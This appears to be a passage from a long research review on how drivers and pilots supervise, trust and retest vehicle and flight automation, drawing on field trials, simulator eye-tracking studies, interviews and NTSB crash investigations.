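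These findings are compatible. Watching a machine can take as much effort as steering, and a driver who adds a phone call may end up with the same total workload while paying less attention to the road. Opposite effects in new and experienced users could also average out to no difference. In one road experiment from the review, experienced users of partial automation found manual driving more demanding than driving with it, while inexperienced users reported no difference.

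The review has less evidence on how people change with use, because most of its studies recorded a single drive of under three hours. Only four collected data for four weeks or longer, and three of those were the 2021 Volvo trial, the Utah commutes and the Virginia Tech work, so the review adds little independent evidence about what happens over a month. Two shorter road experiments in the review compared drivers with different amounts of experience. In Naujoks and colleagues' experiment, experienced drivers did more side tasks with the automation on than in manual driving. In Solís-Marcos and colleagues' experiment, drivers who had used such systems before spent more time looking at an extra task. Both results agree with those from the Virginia Tech owners, but they also compare different people instead of following the same drivers over time.

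Some of the single-drive studies also offer evidence on whether drivers check less as a drive goes on. In a simulator study by Miller and Boyle, drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time in the last part of the drive than in the first, but only with automation. In another, by Zhang and colleagues, after 40 minutes of driving, people responded more slowly to signals with automation than without it. Their alpha power also rose, which suggests fatigue. On real roads, Biondi and colleagues found that response times increased more quickly over a long drive with automation than without it.

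These slower responses raise a problem for the Utah study, because Strayer and colleagues treat slow responses as a sign that drivers are busy watching the road, but tired drivers are slow too. Vasta and Biondi mention a 2018 experiment in which researchers took poorer performance on this kind of task as a sign of lower workload. If that interpretation applied in Utah, the faster responses after six to eight weeks would mean that practice had made drivers more alert rather than less attentive. Response times alone don't show which interpretation is right. Glances away from the road are more direct evidence, and in Miller and Boyle's study they became longer within a drive.

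### What field trials can show

Field trials are the best way to see how drivers supervise automation in everyday life. They show which roads drivers choose for it, what they do with the attention it frees, and how they respond to reminders after receiving hundreds. But the samples are small, with 29 drivers across the three Volvo groups and 14 in the Tesla trial, and there is a lot of unplanned variation. Some of the cars are also dated. The Volvos were 2017 models, and Autopilot did not yet use the Tesla's cabin camera to monitor the driver. Stricter monitoring might prevent some of the lapses in these trials, while a more capable system might encourage others.

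None of these trials counted how often drivers deliberately tested the automation. On most of these measures, a driver who is testing the car's braking looks like any other attentive driver. Researchers could look for such tests by adding a camera at the pedals and coding each approach to slower traffic. They would also need to record how late the driver waited before braking, since a driver may hold a foot over the brake out of habit. They could then find out whether new users test their cars more than experienced ones, and whether owners start testing again after a software update.

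## Studies of pilots in aircraft and flight simulators

Airline pilots have much more training in supervising automation than the drivers in the road trials had, and their procedures specify when to check it. Flights also follow a more regular pattern than drives. They begin and end near the ground, where there is little time to recover from a mistake, and may include hours of cruise in between, when almost nothing happens. If pilots watch the autopilot closely for the first ten minutes and less closely an hour later, they may have gained confidence in it, become tired, or finished a riskier part of the flight.

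### Time since take-off and phase of flight

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a review for the FAA, reports the results. When the pilots looked at the primary flight display, which shows the aircraft's attitude, speed and altitude, they spent about 35% of that time on altitude and vertical speed during the climb, under 20% in cruise and about 25% in the descent.

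Fatigue and growing confidence can't easily explain the rise in the descent, because both should have continued after cruise. Recordings that ended in cruise would have missed this rise and shown a steep decline with time. Looks at the airspeed instead rose throughout, from about 15% in the climb to 20% in cruise and 27% in the descent. Whether pilots seem to check less as a flight goes on therefore depends partly on which instrument the researcher chooses.

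Pilots' attention can also shift sharply within a minute or two. Sarter describes an experiment by Dehais and colleagues in which 12 crews were about to land when air traffic control told them to climb away because of traffic on the runway. The pilots looked outside about 40% of the time during the final approach and less than 5% of the time during the climb.

A researcher could separate the effect of time on checking from the effect of flight phase by comparing the same phase at different times. On a day with four short flights, the fourth take-off is roughly as demanding as the first, so if pilots check less during the fourth, the cause is probably fatigue, confidence or habit. Most of the eye-tracking experiments in Sarter's review instead compare different phases, or compare the pilot flying with the pilot monitoring.

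*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) provides a rough test of whether pilots check less as a flight goes on. Berman, an airline pilot, watched 60 ordinary airline flights from a spare cockpit seat and noted every deviation from procedure he could see, including skipped checks. Longer flights did not have more deviations. If checking declined steadily with time, they should have had more skipped checks. However, a longer flight mostly adds cruise, when procedures require few checks. Half of the flights lasted 1.3 hours or less, so the comparison provides little evidence about the later hours of long flights.

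### A trust threshold that changes with the situation

*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that separates confidence from the demands of the situation. The company Ribbit fitted a small two-seat aeroplane with a system that could taxi, take off, follow a route and land while a pilot supervised from the cockpit or the ground. The researchers, most of whom work for Ribbit, reviewed about 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023.

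In one model, a person's trust in the system ranges from 0 to 1, and the person intervenes when that trust is below the threshold for the situation. For example, a pilot's trust might stay at 0.7 for a whole flight, while the threshold is 0.3 on the taxiway, 0.5 in cruise and 0.8 on landing. The pilot will take over for the landing without having lost any trust.

The threshold was very low during taxiing, when the aircraft moved slowly and little could go wrong. It rose during the take-off roll, and the test pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengages the system. Once the aircraft was high enough to recover from a stall or an engine failure, the threshold fell to a new level for the rest of the climb and the cruise. It reached its highest values during landing, when the pilot again kept a hand ready. The test pilot's trust grew slowly and then levelled off en route, as the system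 kept to its path more precisely than the pilot could.

Between take-off and the middle of the cruise, the threshold falls and trust rises. Both changes give the pilot less reason to check, so it is unclear which one caused any drop in checking over that period. Comparing landings would be more informative. If the pilot's hand hovered over the switch at the first landing and rested in the lap at the fiftieth, the change would probably reflect growing trust. However, Wang and colleagues present sample sequences from each phase of flight instead of following the same phase through the three years. Even a comparison of landings would have problems, since engineers were adjusting the system during the tests.

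The evidence for the trust curves is also weak. Two test pilots and three engineers estimated their own trust afterwards, while reviewing cockpit video, flight displays and graphs from the flights. They relied partly on when they had disengaged the system and on their body language at the time. Trust estimates based on a hand hovering near the controls would be expected to match the hand's position, so the match doesn't confirm the model. Pilots may also keep their hands there because of company advice, regardless of trust. Airline pilots in a Dutch simulator study said that their employer recommends keeping hands near the controls below 10,000 feet.

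Some of the test pilots' interventions had little to do with safety. The pilots sometimes taxied by hand because they were impatient with the system, which accelerated and braked more gently than they would have. In the model, impatience raises the threshold, so the rule still holds, but a high threshold can then represent almost any reason to take over. To test the model properly, researchers would have to measure the threshold before the pilot intervened.

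The pilots also sometimes trusted themselves more than the evidence warranted. In some tests, the aircraft had to rock back and forth at different speeds so engineers could measure its stability. The pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they flew the aircraft themselves than when the system flew it, although they knew the system had finer control.

### Gaze as a measure of trust in air combat

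Researchers at the University of Iowa and Collins Aerospace measured pilots during flight instead of relying on memory. *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes how nine pilots took part in nine live-flight vignettes, which are short staged combat scenarios. An autonomous agent controlled the pilot's own aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot worked on a separate task as mission manager, so the pilot had to divide attention between that task and checking the agent. The researchers recorded how much the pilots cross-checked the agent, when they disengaged it and how hard they were working, and compared these measures with the pilots' own trust ratings. The US military's Air Combat Evolution programme, which develops AI pilots for dogfights, has also assessed trust using eye tracking and how pilots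 use the controls for the AI.

Highland and colleagues studied whether trust could be measured in real time, and they do not state in their summary of the results whether pilots' checking changed over the nine vignettes. Gaze would also be an awkward measure of such a change, because if less cross-checking is counted as more trust, the same data cannot show whether more trust makes pilots check less. The researchers also leave open whether the trust they measured was too high, too low or about right.

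Danger changes much faster in a dogfight than on an airline flight, so a pilot might cross-check more because the opponent has come closer. A researcher who doesn't know which phases of combat raise or lower the pilot's workload could mistake this for a loss of trust. Thompson (2022), in *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, tried to identify those phases while an AI pilot flies. Smith and Schnell, in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tried to direct pilots' attention during live flights.

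### Mode changes that pilots do not check

The 747 experiment is more informative about what pilots check than about when they check it. The pilots looked at the flight mode annunciator, or mode display, only 2.5% of the time. Their glances at it lasted 0.4 seconds on average, compared with 0.6 seconds for the other instruments on the same screen. They preferred to look at altitude, speed and attitude, which showed what the aircraft was actually doing.

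This preference is partly sensible, since the altimeter will show that an aircraft is drifting off its altitude even if the mode display looks normal. But the altimeter can't show what the autopilot will do next. In one part of the scenario, pilots entered a new cruise altitude and the automation switched to a mode in which it would not begin the later descent by itself. Until the aircraft reached the point where it should have started down, every flight instrument would look right, and only the mode display would show the problem.

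The researchers also made the automation display show an inappropriate mode three times during the flight, without changing how the aircraft flew. Each time, between 10 and 12 of the 20 pilots looked at the display. Only one pilot, on one of the three occasions, noticed that the mode was wrong. The test was rather hard, since the instruments the pilots preferred showed nothing wrong and ignoring the mode did no harm. But most of those who looked at the display missed the error, much like the students in the spacecraft simulation who opened every necessary reading and then accepted a wrong diagnosis.

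In a smaller experiment that Sarter describes, Diez and colleagues interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots during simulated flights and asked what their instruments had shown. The pilots remembered altitude and airspeed well, and could say whether some mode was engaged, but often not which one. They had tended to look 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer at the items they remembered correctly. In *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, Mumaw and Billman likewise conclude from the 747 experiment that looking at an indication doesn't guarantee awareness of it.

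Another experiment in Sarter's review, by Björklund and colleagues, recorded when pilots looked at the mode display after 418 mode changes on 12 simulated flights from Amsterdam to London. Pilots looked within 10 seconds in 47% of cases and between 10 and 20 seconds in another 13%. In the remaining 40%, they never visually verified the change. Their checking did not differ significantly between changes caused by the pilots and changes caused by the automation.

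The 40% probably describes individual pilots, not crews. The pilot flying verified 56% of the changes and the other pilot verified 65%, so they missed about 40% on average. At most 35% of the changes could have been missed by both pilots, and if their misses were unrelated, the figure would be about 15%. It may well be higher than 15%, because both pilots tend to be busy at the same time.

It's also unclear how many of these looks were responses to the mode changes. In the 747 experiment, glances lasted 0.4 seconds and took up 2.5% of the time, which works out to about one glance every 16 seconds. Pilots who looked that often, but at random moments, would look within 10 seconds of a mode change about 46% of the time, which is almost exactly what Björklund and colleagues observed. The match could be a coincidence, since the two figures come from different experiments with different pilots,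 but it shows that ordinary scanning could produce about this much apparent verification.

Pilots look at the mode display more often during approaches. In an experiment by Dill and Young, ten airline crews flew various approaches in a NASA simulator, some with equipment failures or unexpected instructions. The pilot flying looked at the display about every 9.5 seconds, and the pilot monitoring about every 4.1 seconds. A pilot who seems to neglect the display over a whole flight may therefore watch it closely during the approach, when a wrong mode would be most dangerous.

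### Where attention goes when the automation behaves

Where pilots look doesn't show whether they are thinking about the flight. In a monitoring study, Jonathan Schooler of UC Santa Barbara and Stephen Casner, a psychologist at NASA, asked pilots at intervals what they were thinking about. According to a university news release, when nothing interrupted the pilots, they reported thoughts unrelated to the flight up to 50% of the time and frequently missed events as a result. Interruptions such as talking to air traffic control kept them busy but also made them miss things.

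An earlier experiment by the same two researchers helps to show when pilots' minds wander. Eighteen 747-400 pilots with an average of about 11,000 flight hours flew an arrival into New York in a simulator. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the task, the flight in general, or something else. The pilots could choose between a higher level of automation, in which the computer worked out when to descend, and a lower level, in which they worked it out themselves.

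Pilots using the higher level of automation thought less about the task at hand (27% of answers, compared with 50%) and more about the rest of the flight (56%, compared with 29%), as designers of cockpit automation had hoped. The share of unrelated thoughts was about the same at both levels and depended more on how well the flight was going. It was 21% while pilots were on course to meet their assigned altitude and speed, but 7% while they were missing them.

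Whether the pilots were handling the automation made an even bigger difference. They reported an unrelated thought in only one of 43 answers when they were setting or programming it, compared with 25 of 101 when they were not touching it. The pilots seem to have let their minds wander mostly at convenient moments, much as the L3Pilot drivers looked away from the road less while the car was overtaking.

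Mind-wandering is only indirect evidence about checking, because a pilot can think about dinner and still glance at the altimeter. But these pilots' minds were more likely to wander when the flight was going to plan, and a flight can appear to be going to plan even when a system has failed.

### Failures that the autopilot hides

An autopilot can hide a failure by correcting for its effects. If one engine loses power, the autopilot steers against the resulting turn and the aircraft keeps flying straight. When an engine lost power on a China Airlines Boeing 747 over the Pacific in 1985, the autopilot kept correcting until the captain disconnected it. The aircraft then rolled over and fell 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

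Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested whether pilots notice gradual problems sooner when flying by hand (*Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, 2025). Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated twin-propeller aeroplane. In one scenario an engine gradually lost power over 60 seconds, and in another ice built up and slowly pushed the nose upwards. Each pilot faced both problems once on autopilot and once in manual flight, and had to call out anything unusual.

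| Problem | Average detection time on autopilot | Average detection time in manual flight |
|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | 20.4 seconds | 20.8 seconds |
| Icing | 77.7 seconds | 69.8 seconds |

Pilots took about as long to notice the engine failure on autopilot as in manual flight, because it also showed on the engine instruments. On autopilot, 13 of the 20 pilots noticed it first from a drop in engine pressure. In manual flight, only seven did, and the other 13 felt or saw the aircraft turning. Pilots on autopilot lost that clue but may have had more time to look at the instruments.

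No display clearly indicated the ice. Pilots noticed it slightly sooner in manual flight than on autopilot, though the difference just missed statistical significance. On autopilot, the only early sign was the control column moving slowly forward as the autopilot pushed against the rising nose. Eight pilots on autopilot noticed nothing until the aircraft began to stall, about a minute and a half after the ice began to form. Two pilots noticed equally late in manual flight, apparently because they had been correcting the nose without realising it.

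Pilots who rested their hands on the column noticed the icing 23 seconds earlier on average than those who did not. Of the 13 who had their hands there, two noticed only at the stall, compared with six of the other seven. This suggests that pilots can monitor effectively by touch, which eye tracking would miss. However, the pilots decided for themselves where to put their hands, so the more watchful ones may have been more likely to hold the column. Holding it also wasn't always enough, and none of the pilots named the column's movement as their first clue to the engine failure.

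The experiment also provides a rare report of pilots running deliberate trials. In manual flight, the ice forced pilots to keep adjusting the trim, which holds the nose at a chosen angle. Some of them stopped adjusting it and took the pressure off the column to see what the aircraft would do. They already suspected a problem, which gave them a reason to try this, and the trial helped them confirm it.

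Pilots might take longer to notice such failures at work, because six of the eight test flights contained a fault and anyone would soon expect another. But the test pilots were also flying an unfamiliar type of aircraft without a colleague, which may have slowed them. In *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight*, the thesis behind the paper, van den Eijkel (2023) describes the pilots' flight hours but does not compare detection times by them. The pilot who was slowest to notice the engine failure in manual flight had not flown for several years, but was not unusually slow in the other scenarios, so this is at most weak evidence that recent practice matters.

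### Flying experience

Other experiments in Sarter's review do compare pilots by experience. Lounis and colleagues had 16 professional pilots and 16 novices land a simulated Airbus A320 by hand. The professionals looked at each instrument more briefly, but more often, and they looked at more instruments. This fits the theoretical point that checking takes a skilled person less effort. Brams and colleagues had 30 airline pilots and 28 novices search an instrument panel for malfunctions. The pilots also looked more briefly than the novices and moved their gaze between instruments more often.

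Among airline pilots, further experience may have the opposite effect. Harris and colleagues tested 18 of them in a virtual-reality simulator, and the more experienced pilots looked at fewer things and in a more orderly sequence, possibly because they knew better where to look.

Most of the studies define experience as total flight hours or hours on a type of aircraft, which doesn't separate skill at flying from experience with the autopilot. So they can't show whether pilots check a particular autopilot less after a thousand uneventful hours with it.

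### Checks that procedures require

Airline procedures set a minimum amount of checking for all pilots, however much they trust the autopilot. In the earlier worked example, an operator with 150 fault-free hours would need to check only every 40 minutes. But if a procedure requires a check at every mode change, and the mode changes every five minutes, the operator still has to check every five minutes.

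Some required checks are deliberate tests of the autopilot. In many light aircraft, the pilot engages the autopilot on the ground before take-off, pushes on the controls to make sure a person can overpower it, and presses the disconnect button. This shows that the pilot can take back control, but not how the autopilot will handle turbulence. In the air, most required checks are callouts and cross-checks. For example, as the aircraft approaches its selected altitude, one pilot calls "one thousand to go", which prompts both pilots to watch whether the aircraft levels off.

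Cross-checks between two pilots can reveal failures that neither would find alone. In an experiment by van Dijk and colleagues that Sarter describes, the airspeeds on the captain's and first officer's displays slowly diverged. Pilots who spent more time looking at each other's displays discovered the problem sooner. The evidence is modest because only six crews took part, but the explanation is simple, since a pilot who looked at only one display had no other airspeed to compare it with.

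Crews carry out most required checks, but by no means all. On the 60 flights he watched, Berman recorded 899 departures from procedure, an average of 15 per flight. Of these, 391 concerned monitoring:

| Type of monitoring lapse | Number on 60 flights |
|---|---|
| Callout late or missing | 211 |
| Verification skipped | 113 |
| Not monitoring the aircraft's state or position | 67 |

The "one thousand to go" call accounted for 140 of the late or missing callouts. Dismukes and Berman point out that a flight offers so many opportunities for error that crews probably made errors in well under 1% of them. That estimate covers all procedures together, so the rate for a particular callout could be much higher. They don't report how many times each callout was due.

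Crews corrected or at least mentioned only 6% of these monitoring lapses, compared with 35% of the errors in primary tasks such as setting up the aircraft's systems. They caught one of the 113 skipped verifications. Unlike wrong settings, which often have visible effects, skipped checks usually have none. When pilots forgot the altitude call, the autopilot still levelled off at the right height, so nothing in the flight reminded them of the call's value.

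Pilots can also respond to a required check without properly carrying it out. Responding to a checklist item without looking at it was one of the two most common checklist errors. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010), a shorter article on the same flights, describes a pilot who has scanned the overhead panel many times before. The pilot glances at a group of eight pressurisation and air controls and thinks they look right. When the checklist comes to pressurisation, the pilot looks at one of the eight and answers "Set".

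Pilots omit some checks deliberately. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, observers reported at least one intentional departure from procedure on 49% of the airline flights in one archive. Omitted altitude callouts and checklists done from memory were among the most common departures. Dismukes and Berman didn't try to separate deliberate omissions from forgotten ones, because an observer can seldom tell which is which. Reminders could help restore checking among pilots who forget, but pilots who think a callout is pointless need a reason to make it.

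The observations offer little support for the idea that pilots start out careful with a new aircraft and then relax. Captains and first officers in their first year in an aircraft type and seat did not make more errors than the others, but Dismukes and Berman don't report that they made fewer. All three airlines hired only experienced pilots, which may have hidden the effects of inexperience. The count also leaves out voluntary checks, so it wouldn't show whether pilots new to an aircraft looked at the mode display more often than procedures require.

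Crews flying together for the first time, or on their first day together, made substantially more errors, although they might have been expected to make fewer if pilots simply checked more when unsure of a partner. Unfamiliarity may give pilots more reason to check while also making the checks harder to carry out, because callouts and cross-checks are joint work and two pilots who have just met have to learn each other's timing. Berman watched from behind and judged where pilots were looking by the direction of their heads, so he may have missed some quick glances and counted some checks that never took place.

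## Interviews, surveys and accident reports

Interviews and surveys are the main evidence on when users go back to testing a system they already know, because users can say when they were testing it on purpose, which recordings seldom show. Accident investigations add detailed records of a few trips on which checking failed.

### Fighter pilots and a system that rarely acts

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS. It predicts the aircraft's path and, if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls it upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. It is meant for pilots who are disoriented or have passed out, so most flights never need it.

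Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, studied 15 test pilots who had worked with the system for a median of two and a half years. Eleven of them marked on a graph how much they had trusted it at first and how much they trusted it at the time of the study, compared with what they thought it could do. They tended to trust it too little at first and still slightly too little by the time of the study. The pilots described their remaining doubt as healthy scepticism and an integral part of their training.

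The graph is weak evidence of good calibration because the pilots rated both the system and their own trust in it, partly from memory. A pilot who overrated the system and trusted it accordingly would still have appeared on the ideal line. The researchers also warn that people who helped develop the system may have been biased in its favour.

Test pilots had unusual opportunities to try out the system described in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015). To decide when it should step in, they flew towards terrain, pulled up by hand when they reached their own comfort limit and rated their anxiety. Seeing the system work was one of the main reasons they came to trust it.

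Squadron pilots can't routinely test the automatic pull-up system by diving at a hillside. According to Edwards AFB, the California base where the Air Force tested the system, pilots have a checklist item to make sure it is on. With this check, pilots can find a system that has been switched off, but not one that is on and would fail to pull up.

Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed operational F-16 pilots in the first year of a field study and judged that they generally trusted the automatic ground collision avoidance system appropriately. Trust depended on healthy scepticism, reliable performance such as lives saved, and a tendency to attribute faults to hardware. Pilots who blame a broken part have reason to recheck that aircraft but not to doubt the design. They may be right about the cause, but the same tendency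 could lead them to dismiss signs of a flaw that every aircraft shares.

The Air Force planned the study to last four years, according to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, so the first-year results can't show what happens once pilots are used to the system. There were early hints that they might come to rely on it more. Three of the 15 test pilots thought it would change how people fly, and one said he had flown lower more comfortably because of it. A pilot who flies lower relies more on the system but gets no new evidence that it works unless it has to intervene.

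### Airline pilots who distrust on purpose

For *Trust but Verify*, Bhana (2010) surveyed 273 pilots at a major US airline, more than three quarters of whom had flown their current aircraft type for over two years. Their comments were most often about suspicion of the automation's reliability and the extra watchfulness it brought. Many described deliberately distrusting the automation. One treated it like a bad co-pilot whenever it was changing modes, and another assumed that it would fail to level off at the selected altitude.

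These pilots mostly tied their checks to events in the flight. One checked six items at every change of course, speed or altitude, including whether the navigation mode was right and the automatic throttles were behaving as planned. Others read each mode change aloud so that the second pilot would check it too. A few chose simpler modes because these demanded more attention. These habits don't depend on whether a pilot doubts the autopilot that day, so they could last through years of faultless service.

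Many of the pilots told Bhana that they had worked out these habits for themselves over years of daily use. If so, experience can lead pilots to add checks as well as drop them. But the survey had no comparison group of newcomers, people tend to remember the habits they are proud of, and careful pilots may have been more likely to write comments. One respondent, who had 36 years in jets and examined other pilots for the airline, wrote that most of those he flew with did not back up the automation with raw data.

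Observation also suggests that a pilot's description of his best habits is a poor estimate of how often he follows them. On the flights that Berman watched, the callout that crews most often missed or made late was the one before levelling off, which is where Bhana's respondent said he expected trouble. The two studies covered different pilots, though, so neither refutes the other.

Over 85% of the pilots said they flew by hand as much as possible, weather and fatigue permitting. Flying by hand maintains the skill they would need after a failure, but it doesn't test the autopilot, because the autopilot is off at the time.

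Trainees can learn more from checking the automation than experienced pilots can, but they find it harder. Bender, Hayden and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Young Pilots' Perception, Training, and Reliance on Automation*, interviewed seven pilots in training and four instructors, mostly current or recent students at a university specialising in aviation. The trainees said their main difficulties included verifying the automation in flight, programming it, and coping with equipment that differed between aircraft. The instructors complained, among other things, that students relied on the automation too much and believed they could sit back and relax.

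Six of the seven trainees said that when they had difficulty with the automation, they disconnected it and flew by hand. This is probably the safest response for a beginner, but it ends the problem before the trainee has found out whether the autopilot was faulty or the programming was wrong, so the trainee may be no better at checking next time. The interviews included only 11 people, all men, so they can't establish how common any of this is. They suggest why new users might check less well even when they have good reason to check more.

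### Testing after a software update

Tesla drivers give the clearest accounts of deliberate retesting, because their cars change often. Tesla designed Autopilot mainly for motorways, and it also sells Full Self-Driving (FSD), a partial automation system that handles city streets as well. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, analysed interviews with 103 users, most of whom had an early test version of FSD.

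One driver tested every update on the same sections of road. If the car did something really bad a few times in one place, he stopped using FSD there until the next update and then tried again. This is a well-designed test because the road stays the same, so a change in the car's behaviour is more likely to come from the software. Trying again after each update also matches the theoretical case in which an update makes the car's past record less relevant.

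Another driver saw no point in repeating a drive without a software update, because the car would only do the same thing again. This reasoning assumes that the software behaves identically every time. For a later study, *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) interviewed 17 FSD users between March and July 2024. One described junctions that he had crossed about a hundred times, where the car did the same thing 98 times and then did something different without warning.

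A driver who tries the junction a few times after an update would usually miss an error like that. If the car goes wrong on 2% of passes, independently each time, the driver has an 18% chance of seeing the problem in ten passes and needs about 35 passes for an even chance. A few test passes can therefore reveal that the car has become much worse, but they can't establish that a rare fault has gone.

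Mukherjee and colleagues also spoke to a driver who said he had to rebuild his trust after each update, while he relearned what the car could and could not do. He was still testing the system after more than three years of use. The sample favours experienced users like him, though. The researchers recruited partly through social media and accepted only people who had used FSD for at least six months, and 15 of the 17 participants used it for at least 90% of their driving.

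Some drivers rely partly on other people's testing. Dikmen surveyed Tesla drivers and found that most consulted several sources of information when their car received an update. Several of Mukherjee and colleagues' participants learned about faults such as braking for no reason from videos and posts before experiencing them on the road. Drivers can use such reports to decide what to check, and many drivers together will find rare faults that one would miss. But the reports describe other cars on other roads, and people may be more likely to post about dramatic failures than about uneventful drives.

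An update can also reduce a driver's need to test the system. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) describes a driver who distrusted Autopilot because it often put him in the wrong lane. He gained confidence after an update made the car require his confirmation before changing lanes, which let him check each manoeuvre while he could still easily refuse it. This may have reassured him as much as any improvement in the car's choice of lane.

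Drivers do not always retest FSD after an update. Some of Nordhoff and De Winter's interviewees stopped using it altogether after a bad release and waited for the next one. The number of drivers who retest is unknown. The researchers kept a category if it came up at least five times, which is enough to show that updates matter to some drivers but not to estimate what share of owners react in each way.

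### New roads, bad weather and surprises

Many of the drivers in these interviews switched off a familiar system when they took it somewhere new, although in theory they should have checked it more often instead. One who normally used FSD supervised it closely in crowded parts of New York and turned it off if it behaved oddly, because he had not tested it there enough. Another said he would probably drive himself for the first few days in a new city, to learn the roads, before turning the system on.

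Using the system only on familiar roads makes sense, because drivers who know the lanes and junctions can pay more attention to what the car is doing and recognise a wrong turn sooner. But these drivers never learn how the system performs on unfamiliar roads. Avoiding bad weather limits their experience in the same way. Nordhoff and De Winter's interviewees gave rain and poor visibility as reasons for disengaging the system, so their experience with it came disproportionately from good conditions.

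Drivers can test an autopilot least in the situations where they most need to know what it will do, because some tests are too dangerous to complete. One driver described waiting to turn left through a gap in oncoming traffic and wondering whether the car would accelerate fast enough. He pressed the accelerator himself, because turning too slowly would mean a collision. Two of Mukherjee and colleagues' participants also pressed the accelerator when the car hesitated at junctions. This kept the traffic moving, but they never learned whether the car would have gone on its own.

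Several drivers turned FSD off at the end of a long day because they were too tired to supervise it properly. The cost formula would instead suggest leaving it on and checking it less often.

Surprises had more varied effects. Two participants in Mukherjee and colleagues' study became more watchful after the car made an unexpected manoeuvre or came too close to other traffic. In Nordhoff and De Winter's interviews, one driver said he left the system off for about a month after his car braked from about 80 to 40 miles an hour on a clear motorway. He would have learned more about how often this happened by keeping it on and watching it closely, but at some risk to himself and the driver behind.

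On an LSE blog, Kari Koskinen and colleagues describe a similar range of responses among Tesla owners on an online forum. They identified three groups, all of which had met similar problems with Autopilot. One group learned to anticipate its mistakes and became confident of handling them. Another kept using it but felt that they had to stay alert, and the third switched it off in certain situations or stopped using it. An unexpected error may therefore lead drivers to check more, become more confident or stop using the system. Many laboratory studies report average trust after a fault, which would not show these differences.

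Drivers also described practising manual driving and takeovers. One of Mukherjee and colleagues' participants sometimes turned FSD off to stay sharp, and others tried out disengagements to make sure they were comfortable taking control. Like the light-aircraft pilot's disconnect test before take-off, these disengagements tested the takeover rather than how well the automation worked.

### How experience changes what drivers report

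Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, analysed the same 103 interviews for changes in behaviour. The interviews are most useful for comparing two systems used by the same people. Drivers said they had become more relaxed with Autopilot about where they looked and where they kept their hands and feet. Some admitted to letting their minds wander, sleeping, or hanging weights on the wheel to trigger its sensor. But FSD made so many mistakes that they stayed constantly on guard.

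Personality can't explain the difference, since many of the drivers used both systems. They seem to have adjusted their supervision to what each system did. But drivers had also used Autopilot for longer, an average of 27 months compared with 8 for FSD, and Tesla had warned the FSD users by email that the car might do the wrong thing at the worst time. Drivers might relax with FSD too once they have used it for longer or its mistakes become rarer.

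Mukherjee and colleagues' later interviews suggest that both attitudes can exist in one group. Some drivers compared supervision to babysitting or said they were always looking for a mistake. Another said he had fallen asleep on the motorway, and one said it was possible to zone out and not remember driving. All of them had used FSD for at least six months, so experience alone doesn't determine which attitude a driver has.

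*Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) reports interviews with 60 Australian drivers. Not all of them were supervising such ambitious systems, since driver assistance includes much simpler features. Over-reliance and complacency were common. The paper groups the changes under four themes: weaker driving skills, a different sense of risk, less engagement in driving, and adaptation to warnings. None of these is about testing the system, so deliberate retesting may be mainly a habit of enthusiasts whose cars change every few weeks.

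Interviews depend on memory, and people remember one frightening swerve better than months of ordinary driving. A diary reduces this problem because the driver writes while memories are fresher. Mica Endsley, a specialist in situation awareness (how well people keep track of what is happening around them), recorded her first six months with a Tesla Model S and published the results in 2017. She reported confusion about which mode the car was in, unexpected interactions between modes, and awareness of the road that varied more than in manual driving. However, she was a single driver with expert knowledge of attention, and keeping the diary probably made her watch the car more closely.

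Self-image also affects these accounts. Drivers know that the law expects them to pay attention, and owners who have paid thousands of dollars for a system may prefer to describe themselves as skilled supervisors of it. Of the 103 Tesla users, 91% were men, and the researchers recruited them through online communities. Tesla had also chosen early FSD users partly by their safety scores. Admissions of sleeping or cheating the wheel sensor are more believable than claims of constant vigilance, because drivers have little reason to invent such lapses. Cameras recorded some similar lapses in the month-long trials on public roads.

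### Three crashes

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious accidents and can obtain vehicle data, phone records and interviews that researchers rarely see. Three of its investigations involve people with very different amounts of experience.

In March 2018 a Tesla Model X on Autopilot left its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a damaged barrier at about 70 miles an hour, killing its driver, Walter Huang. The NTSB reported in 2020 that Huang had told his wife and a friend that the car tended to steer towards that barrier. Data from the car showed that it had done so on earlier trips and that he had corrected it. On the day of the crash, the car detected no hands on the wheel in the final six seconds, and a game was active on his phone. Mukherjee and colleagues cite the crash as a case where design gaps combined with the driver's over-reliance.

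Huang had found a failure in the system, knew where it happened and had talked about it. All of the learning models predict that he would check closely there. One possible reason he did not is that his earlier corrections had worked. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, an aid's errors lowered trust less when the participant still got the right answer. The car may also have passed the barrier correctly on most days. Or Huang may not have noticed where he was or remembered the danger as he approached.

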